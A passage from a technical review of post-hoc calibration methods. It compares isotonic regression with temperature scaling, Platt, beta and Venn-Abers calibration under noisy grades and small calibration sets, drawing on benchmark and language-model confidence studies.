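On all three data sets, calibrating on the noisy labels was worse than not calibrating. The flipped labels made the network look less accurate than it was, and therefore overconfident, so the fitted temperature was too high. Temperature scaling has only one parameter and can hardly overfit, so this result shows that a less flexible curve does not protect against this bias. The correction removed most of the harm.

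The correction depends on how accurately the noise is estimated. In another experiment, Penso trained the networks on noisy labels and estimated the error rates during training. This worked fairly well on balanced data, but the estimate was poor on the full chest X-ray set, where more than 60% of the images show no disease. With 5% noise on that set, the corrected method had an error of 0.128, compared with 0.059 when ignoring the noise and 0.043 when correcting with the true rates. On the skin lesions with 20% noise, the estimated correction gave an error of 0.065, much lower than the 0.191 from ignoring the noise but still higher than the 0.048 of the uncalibrated network.

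Hanada and Futami estimate the error rates from repeated grading. If several graders mark the same answers and make their mistakes independently, they can agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to the truth. For graders 1 and 2, the covariance of their marks is

$$(b_1-a_1)(b_2-a_2)\,\mu(1-\mu),$$

where μ is the overall share of right answers. Three graders give three such covariances, and together with the pattern of all three marks these determine μ and every grader's error rates. Two graders are enough if the answers also fall into a low-confidence and a high-confidence group with different accuracies. One grader is generally not enough, however many answers there are.

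They then replace each mark *A* with a corrected label (*A* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*). For a grader with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, a mark of "right" becomes 1.118 and a mark of "wrong" becomes −0.059. These values aren't meaningful for a single answer, but their average over a large enough group is close to the true accuracy. To get a noise-corrected ECE, they average the corrected labels from several graders, giving more weight to the more reliable graders, and use the result in place of the ordinary grade in the ECE formula. PAV could fit the same labels under squared loss, with the fitted values cut off at 0 and 1. Huber's loss would be a poor choice for these labels because the correction works only for the mean.

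Hanada and Futami tested recalibration on four data sets about income, credit default, mortgages and medical spending. They trained the classifiers on the original labels, then had two to four simulated graders label the calibration items with some errors. The table gives the ECE, measured against the original labels, for the method closest to an isotonic fit among those they tested, which assigns each fixed bin its average label.

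| Data | No recalibration | Average of the noisy marks | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| Credit default | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| Mortgages | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| Medical spending | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

Recalibrating on the uncorrected labels made calibration worse on three data sets and left it about the same on the fourth. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, plain isotonic regression lowered the ECE even at 40% noise. The results probably differ because their forests were trained on noisy labels and so started out badly calibrated, whereas these classifiers and Penso's were trained on clean ones. A language model is seldom trained on the same faulty grades that are used to calibrate it, so Penso's main tests and Hanada and Futami's better indicate what happens when a team grades its answers carelessly. The correction does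 not always help, and when combined with temperature scaling it raised the ECE on the medical-spending data from 0.107 to 0.121.

Taking a majority vote among graders reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If three graders each make independent errors 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Both approaches rely on graders making independent errors, but three language models used as graders might all accept the same fluent, false answer, and their agreement would look the same as agreement on a correct one. The correction also assumes that a grader's error rates don't vary with the confidence score, which would be false if confident answers were more persuasive.

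To test the method where these assumptions might not hold, Hanada and Futami used real human labels. Three people had classified each of many small photographs, and the task was to tell animals from vehicles. Ordinary recalibration on those labels reduced the ECE from 0.028 to 0.005 when measured against the average of the three people's labels, but it made calibration worse when measured against the original reference labels. The corrected method raised the apparent ECE to 0.043 but improved calibration to the reference labels. The noise-corrected ECE, which used only the human responses, moved in the right direction in both cases. A team that tests its calibration map on answers from the same faulty grader could therefore choose the worse map because its measured ECE is lower.

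## Benchmark comparisons of isotonic calibration on small sets

A small calibration set can mislead even when every grade in it is correct. Suppose a chatbot's eight most confident answers are all right and its ninth is wrong. PAV gives the top eight a calibrated confidence of 1.0. If the true accuracy for such answers is 0.8, all eight will still be right 17% of the time (0.8⁸ = 0.168). Even if it is 0.69, this will happen about 5% of the time.

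Changing the loss does not help. At a value of 1.0 all eight errors are zero, so squared loss, Huber's loss and Tukey's biweight are all minimized there. A robust loss helps by reducing the influence of outliers, and these eight errors include none.

### Overfitting at the ends of the map

An isotonic fit assigns a confidence of 1 to every correct answer that scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer. The number of these answers depends on the model's accuracy and hardly at all on the size of the set. If accuracy is 0.8 throughout the upper range of scores, there are four of them on average, whether the set has 100 items or 100,000.

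In a larger set, those few answers span a narrower range of scores, so their effect on the Brier score soon becomes negligible. The log loss, however, can still be infinite. Suppose a team fits the map on some answers and tests it on equally many others. The highest-scored wrong answer in the two sets combined is as likely to be in the test set as in the calibration set. If it is in the test set, and the next calibration answer below it is right, the map gives it a probability of 1 and the log loss is infinite. With an accuracy of 0.8 near the top, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% at any sample size. The bottom of the map adds a similar risk.

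*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the usual remedy of replacing 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. This makes the log loss finite but dependent on ε. One confident error has a log loss of 6.9 if ε is 0.001 and 13.8 if ε is 0.000001. Laplace smoothing, which gives the block of eight a value of 9/10, reduces the loss to 2.3.

The middle of the map can also overfit, but the number of steps in the fit is limited. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that an isotonic fit to *n* right-or-wrong grades has at most about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ distinct values. Each block's value is a fraction whose denominator is at most the size of the block, and different blocks need different fractions. Few fractions have small denominators (0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on), so a fit with many steps must have some large blocks.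 Their exact formula allows at most 20 values for 100 answers and 89 for 1,000, so blocks average at least five answers in the smaller set and eleven in the larger one.

From this limit, assuming only independent draws and right-or-wrong grades, they derive a guarantee that the expected calibration error of an isotonic map shrinks to zero as the set grows. The bound falls roughly like $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes about 64 times as many answers. The proof relies on the steps that make isotonic maps look crude, because they form groups of answers whose accuracy can be checked. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, because its curve gives different scores different probabilities and so never forms these groups.

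### The thousand-item rule

A common rule of thumb is that isotonic calibration needs about 1,000 items. The scikit-learn user guide, in *Probability calibration*, recommends isotonic regression over Platt scaling only above roughly that number. It cites *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which measured how much data the two methods need to be effective. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues, 2020) cites the same paper for a minimum of 1,000 to 2,000 items, depending on the learning algorithm.

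The figure therefore marks the point at which isotonic regression began to outperform Platt scaling on the classifiers of 2005. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that boosted trees distort probabilities in an S-shaped pattern, which suits Platt scaling. Isotonic regression needs a lot of data to match Platt scaling when the true pattern has that shape. With other patterns, Platt scaling's logistic curve has an error that more data cannot remove, so isotonic regression can outperform it with less data.

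The total number of items is also a poor measure of how much evidence a set contains. If a model is 98% accurate, a set of 1,000 answers has only about 20 errors to show how the error rate varies with confidence, compared with about 400 if the model is 60% accurate.

*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written art criticism, compares an isotonic map with an S-shaped one on 50 to 295 calibration items. It finds no clear size at which one map starts to outperform the other. The table gives the mean absolute error on 155 other items and, for the three smaller sizes, how much that error varied over 30 random draws.

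| Calibration items | Isotonic | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.461 ± 0.023 | 0.457 ± 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.445 ± 0.014 | 0.450 ± 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.443 ± 0.010 | 0.447 ± 0.004 |
| 295 | 0.449 | 0.446 |

With 50 items, both methods had slightly higher error on average than the raw scores, which had an error of 0.454. The two methods' average errors never differed by more than 0.005, but the isotonic results varied 1.6 to 2.7 times as much from draw to draw. This variation matters to a team that will collect one calibration set and fit one map. The true difference in stability could be larger or smaller, because every draw came from the same 295 items and the larger draws overlapped heavily.

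### CalArena

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of calibration methods so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment pairs a trained model with a data set. The researchers fitted every method on the model's predictions for one group of items and scored it on another. In 1,159 experiments the outcome is yes or no, as it is for right-or-wrong grades. Of these, 832 use classical models such as random forests on tabular data, 314 use newer models on tabular data, and 13 use image classifiers.

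They rank methods by how much the calibration map *g* lowers the Brier score on test items:

$$\Phi(g)=\text{Brier}(\text{raw scores})-\text{Brier}(\text{scores after } g).$$

A calibration map takes only the model's score as input, so it cannot make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Any fall in the expected Brier score must therefore come from better calibration. However, a map can lose information by giving different scores the same value, and Φ includes this loss.

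The table shows average improvements for isotonic regression and five alternatives, multiplied by 100. Negative numbers mean that calibration made the forecasts worse.

| Method | Brier: classical tabular | Brier: newer tabular | Brier: images | Log loss: classical tabular | Log loss: newer tabular | Log loss: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | −16.22 | −2.91 | −23.39 |
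| Centred isotonic | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 | −16.19 | −3.02 | −37.54 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 | 1.62 | 1.28 | 115.15 |
| Platt, on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 102.37 |
| Beta | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 111.55 |
| Quadratic | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 97.11 |

Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score in all three groups, but it ranked only 12th, 10th and 8th among 20 entries, including one with no calibration. The gains on tabular data were tiny. An improvement of 0.23 in the table means the Brier score fell by 0.0023, with a 95% interval of ±0.0043. Most of these models were already well calibrated. On the classical tabular data, leaving the scores unchanged beat about half of the other methods in a typical experiment.

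The problem at the ends of the map appears in the log-loss columns. Isotonic regression raised the average log loss in every group, even though it improved the Brier score. On the image data, Venn-Abers lowered the log loss by 1.15, while isotonic regression raised it by 0.23. The averages are finite, so the scoring software presumably replaced exact zeros with a tiny probability, and the size of the increase depends partly on that probability.

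Step-shaped maps look much better on ECE than on the Brier score. On the classical tabular data, the method with the best ECE sorted the scores into ten bins with equal numbers of scores and replaced each score with its bin's observed accuracy. It ranked last on the Brier score, where it did worse than no calibration. Isotonic regression ranked 12th on the Brier score and 5th on ECE, while quadratic scaling ranked 1st on the Brier score and 13th on ECE.

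This reversal occurs because ECE does not measure the information a map loses when it gives many answers the same value, and because ECE includes chance error, which is larger when the forecasts are spread over more bins. Suppose a model gives 300 test answers perfectly calibrated probabilities, spread evenly over 15 bins. With 20 answers per bin, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.07. A map that gave all 300 answers a probability of 0.5, their true average accuracy, would have an ECE of only about 0.02. Comparing calibration methods by ECE on a small test set therefore tends to favor the coarsest map.

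Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps generally outperform step-shaped ones. They attribute the success of the best flexible methods to penalties that prevent overfitting. One such method, which fits a smooth curve called a spline and penalizes its curvature, ranked second by Brier score on the classical tabular data. Isotonic regression did worst in eight image experiments with 1,000 classes, where each class needed its own map and the average Brier score rose by 0.0146.

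CalArena doesn't establish how many items isotonic regression needs, because its published results are not broken down by calibration set size, though the released data list the size of every set. The benchmark also contains no language models and no deliberately mislabelled items.

### Isotonic regression against temperature scaling

*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) reports a much less favorable result for isotonic regression. Virdee compared it with temperature scaling under four controlled conditions within a single data set. In the table, a negative change means the Brier score improved.

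| Condition | Brier change: temperature | Brier change: isotonic | Slope: temperature | Slope: isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling helped a little in every condition. Isotonic regression helped slightly in C3 but made the results much worse in the other three. The slope comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme.

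The isotonic slopes are probably so low because some values are at or near 0 or 1. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the software has to clip them, and a few clipped values far from the rest can flatten the regression line. The Brier score doesn't use log-odds, so it avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence here.

Virdee gives no confidence intervals for the Brier changes or slopes and doesn't state how many items the calibration sets contained. The Brier increases of 0.03 to 0.06 are more than ten times as large as isotonic regression's average gain on CalArena's tabular data. A very small calibration set could explain them, but so could fitting the map under one condition and using it under another. The results therefore show that isotonic regression can make Brier scores much worse, but not how small a set has to be for that to happen.

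*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on a standard data set about telephone customers who cancel their contracts. The researchers tested five classifiers with 15 random seeds each, measuring ECE and the Brier score. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five classifiers, and temperature scaling failed on the tree-based models. These models were trained with extra weight on the rarer class, which pushed their probabilities towards two peaks.

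Temperature scaling only stretches or shrinks the log-odds, so a forecast of 0.5 stays at 0.5. If only a quarter of the customers with that forecast leave, temperature scaling can't correct it, but isotonic regression can if enough customers have that forecast. The choice between the methods depends on whether isotonic regression's error from chance variation in the sample is larger than temperature scaling's error from its restricted shape.

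### Smoothing the steps

Several methods are designed to reduce chance error in an isotonic map. None removes a consistent bias in the grades, such as the pull towards 1/2 that random flips cause. Some can dilute an isolated wrong grade by averaging it with the grades of more answers, but none screens for suspicious labels as LWCAL does.

*Centred isotonic regression* runs PAV, then places each block's value at the block's average confidence and joins these points with straight lines. In the ten-answer example, the blocks with values 1/3 and 2/3 have average confidences of 0.60 and 0.783. An answer at 0.70 lies between these points and gets 0.52 instead of 0.67, while an answer at 0.85 gets 0.80. The new map rises where PAV's map is flat, so it preserves more of the model's ranking.

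On CalArena's tabular data with yes-or-no outcomes, centring raised the average Brier improvement from 0.23 to 0.30 for the classical models and from 0.15 to 0.21 for the newer ones. On the image data, centring lowered the average improvement from 3.02 to 2.60. Berta and colleagues cite the gap between the two methods as evidence that smoothness matters. The image results go against this, although they cover only 13 experiments on three data sets.

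Centring does not improve the ends of the map, because the top block's value is still 1 from the block's centre upwards. This explains why the two methods have nearly the same log loss on classical tabular data.

Centring can reduce the effect of a single wrong grade. If the grader mistakenly marks the answer at 0.95 as wrong, its ordinary isotonic value falls from 1 to 0.60, while its centred value falls only to 0.89. However, this smaller drop depends entirely on one right answer at 0.99, which raises the line. *Probability Calibration Trees* describes an earlier smoothing method that replaces straight lines with a smooth rising spline through selected points of the isotonic fit.

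### Venn-Abers and Bayesian averaging

Venn-Abers prediction, Vovk and Petej's method of fitting the map twice, gives two values for a new answer: $p_0$ if it is marked wrong and $p_1$ if it is marked right. CalArena combines them into a single probability:

$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

With this choice, the extra log loss from not knowing the grade in advance is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Setting the two extra losses equal gives $p/(1-p)=p_1/(1-p_0)$, and solving for *p* gives the formula.

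Suppose a new answer scores above the eight right ones from the start of this section. If we mark it right, it joins a block containing only right answers, so $p_1=1$. If we mark it wrong, it merges with the eight, and $p_0=8/9$ as long as the next block down has a lower value. The combined probability is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, the same as with Laplace smoothing. It can never be exactly 1, because marking the new answer wrong always keeps $p_0$ below 1, so the log loss stays finite without an arbitrary ε.

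In CalArena, Venn-Abers improved the log loss in all three groups of yes-or-no experiments, and it had the best average Brier score and log loss on the image data. On tabular data, its Brier score was only slightly better than plain isotonic regression's. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) reports stronger results for a cross-validated version, which consistently outperformed both Platt scaling and isotonic regression. That version uses each part of the data in turn for calibration and combines the results, so no graded item is set aside only for calibration.

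The Venn-Abers guarantee does not protect against wrong labels, because it concerns the grade an answer would receive. If the grader rejects one in ten right answers, the method is calibrated to the grader's decisions rather than to the truth.

*Bayesian isotonic calibration* replaces the single best-fitting step function with an average over many non-decreasing maps. It starts with a prior probability for every such map, raises the weight of those that make the observed grades likely, and averages their values. After eight right answers, a map with a top value of 0.8 has lost weight but still contributes, so the average is below 1. If all accuracies are equally likely beforehand, the average for a single group of eight right answers is 9/10.

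The prior has a large influence on a set this small. If the map has five steps and every rising sequence of five values is equally likely beforehand, the top step tends to be high before any answers are graded. Eight right answers on that step bring its average to 13/14, or 0.93, before counting any grades on lower steps. Averaging over many possible maps spreads out the effect of an isolated mistaken grade, but a model that treats every grade as correct still learns the biased accuracy.

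CalArena did not test Bayesian isotonic calibration. The closest method it tested averages over many ways of dividing the scores into bins with equal counts, but doesn't require the calibrated values to rise from bin to bin. This method ranked first or second on ECE in all three groups but between 15th and 17th on the Brier score. Averaging alone was therefore not enough to make step-shaped maps competitive on the Brier score, although requiring the values to rise might have improved the result.

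### Wider blocks and extra calibration data

A developer can also merge neighbouring blocks until the confidence interval for each block's accuracy is narrow enough. For eight right answers out of eight, an exact 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 1. If the next block has nine right answers out of twelve, merging the two gives 17 out of 20, which lowers the estimate to 0.85 but hardly narrows the interval, which now runs from 0.62 to 0.97. Narrowing it to about ±0.05 at this accuracy would take roughly 200 answers. A calibration set of 300 could support only one such block, so the map would give every answer the same confidence.

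Merging answers into larger blocks reduces the effect of isolated grading errors. Marking one correct answer wrong lowers a block's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points if the block has eight answers, but by only half a point if it has 200. Merging also discards information, and the same kind of loss made bins with equal numbers of answers do so badly on CalArena's Brier score.

Generating extra calibration data avoids that loss by using the available labels more than once. Alasalmi and colleagues repeatedly split the training data at random, trained a classifier on one part and recorded its scores on the other. This produced as many pairs of scores and labels as they wanted. In one version they fitted the map to the pairs directly, and in another they grouped the pairs first and fitted it to each group's average score and share of positives. The final classifier could then train on all the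 data.

They tested the idea with a near-isotonic method, which penalizes decreases in the calibration map but doesn't forbid them. They knew the true probabilities for an artificial data set of 200 items, so they could measure the error directly. The table gives the mean squared error. "Held-out set" means they reserved a tenth of the training data, about 18 items, for calibration.

| Classifier | No calibration | Held-out set | Generated and grouped data |
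|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.072 |
| Support vector machine | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Random forest | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| Neural network | 0.047 | 0.106 | 0.039 |

Calibrating on the tiny held-out set made every classifier worse. Using generated data avoided this harm for all four classifiers and improved on the raw scores for two. On six real data sets with held-out sets of 64 to 138 items, the map fitted to the held-out set failed to improve calibration in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and data set. With generated and grouped data, calibration improved for naive Bayes on all six data sets and for random forests on five, though one of the random forest gains was not statistically significant.

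Another test, with few examples of one class, shows how much the ends of the map affect log loss. For a random forest distinguishing the letters O and Q, the held-out map barely changed the mean squared error (0.022, against 0.021 for the raw scores) but raised the log loss from 0.171 to 1.100. Using generated and grouped data lowered the log loss to 0.183. Grouping helps because it gives the map fractions to fit instead of only zeros and ones.

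This method reduces sampling error without any new grading, but a mislabeled item keeps its wrong label in every split that includes it. The method also requires retraining the classifier many times, which is rarely possible with a large language model. A team could still use it for a small separate model that predicts whether the language model's answers are right.

### Logistic maps with few parameters

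The most reliable way to limit sampling error in these benchmarks is to allow the map fewer shapes. For a confidence score *p* and the logistic function σ, Platt scaling on log-odds fits

$$g(p)=\sigma\!\left(\alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta\right).$$

Temperature scaling fixes β at zero. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) introduced beta calibration, which gives log *p* and log(1 − *p*) separate coefficients, so the curve can bend differently at the two ends. Quadratic scaling adds the square of the log-odds. Every graded answer helps determine these two or three parameters, so the calibrated value at the highest scores does not depend only on the few answers there. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration beat the largest share of rival methods on average across the three groups of yes-or-no experiments.

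The formula matters as much as the number of parameters. When the model outputs probabilities, scikit-learn's version of Platt scaling applies the S-shaped curve to *p* itself. On CalArena this version improved the Brier score by 0.16, 0.05 and 1.08 in the units of the earlier table, less than isotonic regression did in every group. The version on log-odds can leave well-calibrated scores unchanged, because it reproduces the raw scores exactly when α = 1 and β = 0. An S-shaped curve in *p* can't do this because it is never a straight line. Whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression does better on a small set can therefore depend on which version of Platt scaling the researchers used.

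In the ten-answer example, Platt scaling on log-odds maps confidences of 0.50, 0.95 and 0.99 to about 0.26, 0.92 and 0.99. Isotonic calibration maps them to 0, 1 and 1. The Platt estimate is much less extreme at the low end.

However, the logistic fit is not robust to a wrong label. If the grader mistakenly marks the answer at 0.95 as incorrect, the logistic values become about 0.36, 0.65 and 0.78. The isotonic fit changes only between 0.70 and 0.95, whereas the logistic curve changes everywhere, even at 0.50. A very confident answer has log-odds far from the others, so its grade strongly affects the slope. In a set of several hundred answers, one such error would have little effect, but consistent grading errors would still bias the curve.

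## Studies of language-model confidence and evaluation sets

Language models write free text, so researchers have to decide how to grade each answer and how to get a confidence score for it. Several studies from 2026 fit isotonic maps to such scores, mostly using right-or-wrong grades. Separate audits measure how many of those grades are wrong.

### Confidence scores and grades

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence scores for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of mathematics questions. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school word problems, and GSMHard repeats GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

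The simplest confidence score averages the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. It is usually close to 1 even for wrong answers, because a model that has written out a faulty calculation assigns very high probability to the result. Averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower raw ECE in all 15 combinations of model and data. The whole-response average tends to rise during responses that end in a right answer and fall during those that end in a wrong one.

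Researchers can also use a self-check called p(True). They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and divide the probability the model assigns to "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Other studies ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or they measure how often its repeated answers agree.

Grading methods also differ. For multiple-choice questions, a script compares the chosen letter with the answer key. Ma and colleagues' script searches each response for a number after a fixed marker and compares that number with the key. For longer answers, researchers often ask another language model to grade the answer against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain.

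### Isotonic and Platt scaling on mathematics questions

Ma and colleagues fitted their maps on 700 to 7,473 graded answers and tested them on 300 to 1,319 others. The table gives the ECE for five of their combinations.

| Model, data and score | Accuracy | Raw | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard, answer tokens | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K, answer tokens | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
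| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard, answer tokens | 0.701 | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP, answer tokens | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K, self-check | 0.775 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.044 |

With the answer-token average, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than "Platt scaling" in all 15 combinations, but the "Platt scaling" for those scores was temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. For the self-check, Ma and colleagues used the full two-parameter Platt curve, and isotonic regression had the lower ECE in six combinations, the higher in eight and the same in one. Much of isotonic regression's apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing it with a weaker, one-parameter method.

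In the last row, calibration was worse after isotonic regression. The 95% intervals overlap (0.039 to 0.077 before, 0.056 to 0.098 after), so this may be chance. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the calibration set had 7,473 answers. The four token-probability scores for the same model and data also ended at 0.074 or 0.075, which suggests a common cause. An isotonic map reproduces the average accuracy of its calibration set, which here came from GSM8K's public training questions. If the model had seen those questions before, it would do better on them than on the test questions, and the map would overestimate its test accuracy. But Platt scaling reached 0.044 on the same self-check scores, so earlier exposure to the questions may not be the whole explanation.

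Scores can also have a low ECE without being informative. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score from 0.298 to 0.217, but giving every answer a probability of 0.701, the model's overall accuracy, would have scored slightly better, at 0.210. Calibration corrected the average confidence, but the answer-token probabilities hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

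### Why accurate models need more graded answers

Ma and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set for Llama-3.1-8B. Calibrating on as few as 50 graded answers substantially reduced the ECE on all three data sets, but a stable improvement took more answers on GSM8K and SVAMP than on GSMHard. They attribute this difference to the number of wrong answers in the sample, which are the only ones that reveal overconfidence. At 82% accuracy, 50 random answers include about nine wrong ones, compared with 32 or 33 at 35% accuracy.

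For a very accurate model, the sample may contain no errors. Qwen3-8B got 97.2% of SVAMP questions right, so a random set of 50 answers would contain no errors about 24% of the time. The isotonic map would then give every answer a probability of 1.

How much recalibration on a small set helps also depends on the size of the original calibration error. With 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.07 on GSMHard, while the raw ECE is 0.17 on GSM8K and 0.62 on GSMHard. A rough estimate of accuracy therefore removes most of the calibration error on GSMHard, but on GSM8K the estimate's own error is nearly a third of the calibration error.

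Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the model's errors. A developer who does this has to reweight the answers, or the calibration map would underestimate the model's accuracy. The sample would also include more grading mistakes, because correct answers marked wrong would be counted as errors.

### Stated confidence in small models

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Shen fitted each map on 200 answers and tested it on 1,271 or 617 others.

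Isotonic regression lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and task. The exception was the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, where the ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.028. Isotonic regression did better than two-parameter Platt scaling in 12 combinations, worse in seven and equally well in three.

These gains came from scores that contained little information. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every combination, whether the model was right 25% or 90% of the time. Shen measured how often a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one and found rates from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The isotonic fit reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to five on average, and to one in the worst cases. Shen therefore used Platt scaling, which keeps all the levels, to decide when a model should defer to a person.

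*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between measures in larger models. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.009, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.034. The two methods had almost equal Brier scores, at 0.231 and 0.232. A constant forecast would have scored about 0.249.

### Moving a map to another model or task

A calibration map describes one model's scores on one kind of question. Ma and colleagues fitted a map to Qwen3-4B's answer-token scores on GSM8K and applied it unchanged to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions. The ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.624.

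All of Llama's answers fell into a single bin, and the published ECE and Brier score both match a map that gave every answer a probability of about 0.20, although 82% were right. Qwen's answer-token probabilities are almost all very close to 1, so Llama's slightly lower ones probably fell at the bottom of Qwen's range. Platt scaling did even worse. Its ECE of 0.824 means that it gave Llama's answers probabilities near zero.

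A lower ECE after a transfer can be a coincidence. On GSMHard, the same Qwen map cut Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.150, but Llama's accuracy there was 35%, so assigning every answer a confidence of 0.20 would also give an ECE of 0.150.

Calibration maps transferred between data sets in only one direction. Llama's GSM8K map lowered its ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but the GSMHard map raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. An overconfident model benefits from almost any downward correction, but a correction learned on hard questions is too strong for easy ones. Shen found the same problem with decision thresholds. For five models, he chose a threshold that kept the error rate on ARC within 20% and reused it on TruthfulQA. With raw scores, every model exceeded the limit there, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

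A few newly graded answers can be enough to recalibrate a transferred confidence score if it still ranks answers well. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to predict whether another model's answer is right. They applied it to four models whose answers it had never seen, then refitted its scores on 100 graded answers. Over 25 random splits, the pooled ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression. One hundred answers is far below the usual rule of 1,000 items, although ECE favours coarse maps.

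### Success rates and expert scores

Ma, Shen and Hayes and their colleagues all used right-or-wrong grades. Huber's loss can change the isotonic blocks only in studies with graded outcomes.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used such an outcome. They argue that many decisions depend on how likely a model is to solve a question, rather than on whether one particular answer is right. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share that were right as the outcome. They call agreement between confidence and this success rate *capability calibration*. If μ is the true success rate, *C* the grade of one random answer and *s* the confidence, then

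$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

The last term doesn't depend on *s*, so under squared loss, single grades and success rates lead to the same ideal map. Success rates vary less by chance, though. With 100 answers, the standard error of a success rate is at most 0.05.

Yang and colleagues tested three models on seven data sets, using stated confidence and a self-check that asks whether the model can answer the question. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score in 41 of 42 cases. For Qwen3-8B's self-check on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the score fell from 0.601 to 0.028. The score worsened only for gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on MATH, rising from 0.0186 to 0.0216.

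Huber's loss would be risky here. Suppose that, at one level of confidence, a model's success rate is 0.95 on 80% of the questions and 0.10 on the other 20%. The mean is 0.78, but the Huber value with δ = 0.1 is 0.925. The low rates are probably genuine failures, although a wrong answer key can produce the same pattern by making the grader reject a right answer all 100 times. Repeated sampling averages out the model's randomness but doesn't correct errors in the key.

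Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used isotonic regression to correct scores from AI judges rather than a model's own confidence. Three AI judges scored diagnoses for cases from a public hospital in South Africa on a scale of 1 to 5, and were on average about one point stricter than panels of two specialists. The researchers fitted a separate map for each judge and each of four scoring criteria, using 300 expert-panel scores of AI diagnoses and 30 of the hospital's own diagnoses.

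The maps removed the average difference by construction, but they also shrank the gap between the best and worst diagnosticians from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the maps raising all the scores toward the ceiling of 5. Random variation in the judges' scores would also flatten the maps.

Huber's loss could protect these maps from an odd expert score, but the benefit would be small. If the 330 scores were spread evenly over the judges' five possible values, each value would have 66 expert scores. One expert score that was wrong by the maximum of four points would then move the mean by only 0.06. Ordinary disagreement among experts is a bigger problem. When a second panel rescored 30 of the diagnoses, its rank correlation with the first panel was 0.40 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 0.68 for the AI judges. Neither the second panel nor the AI judges saw the case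 notes. The second panel's correlation is less certain because it is based on 30 diagnoses, while the judges' is based on 300.

### How many answer keys are wrong

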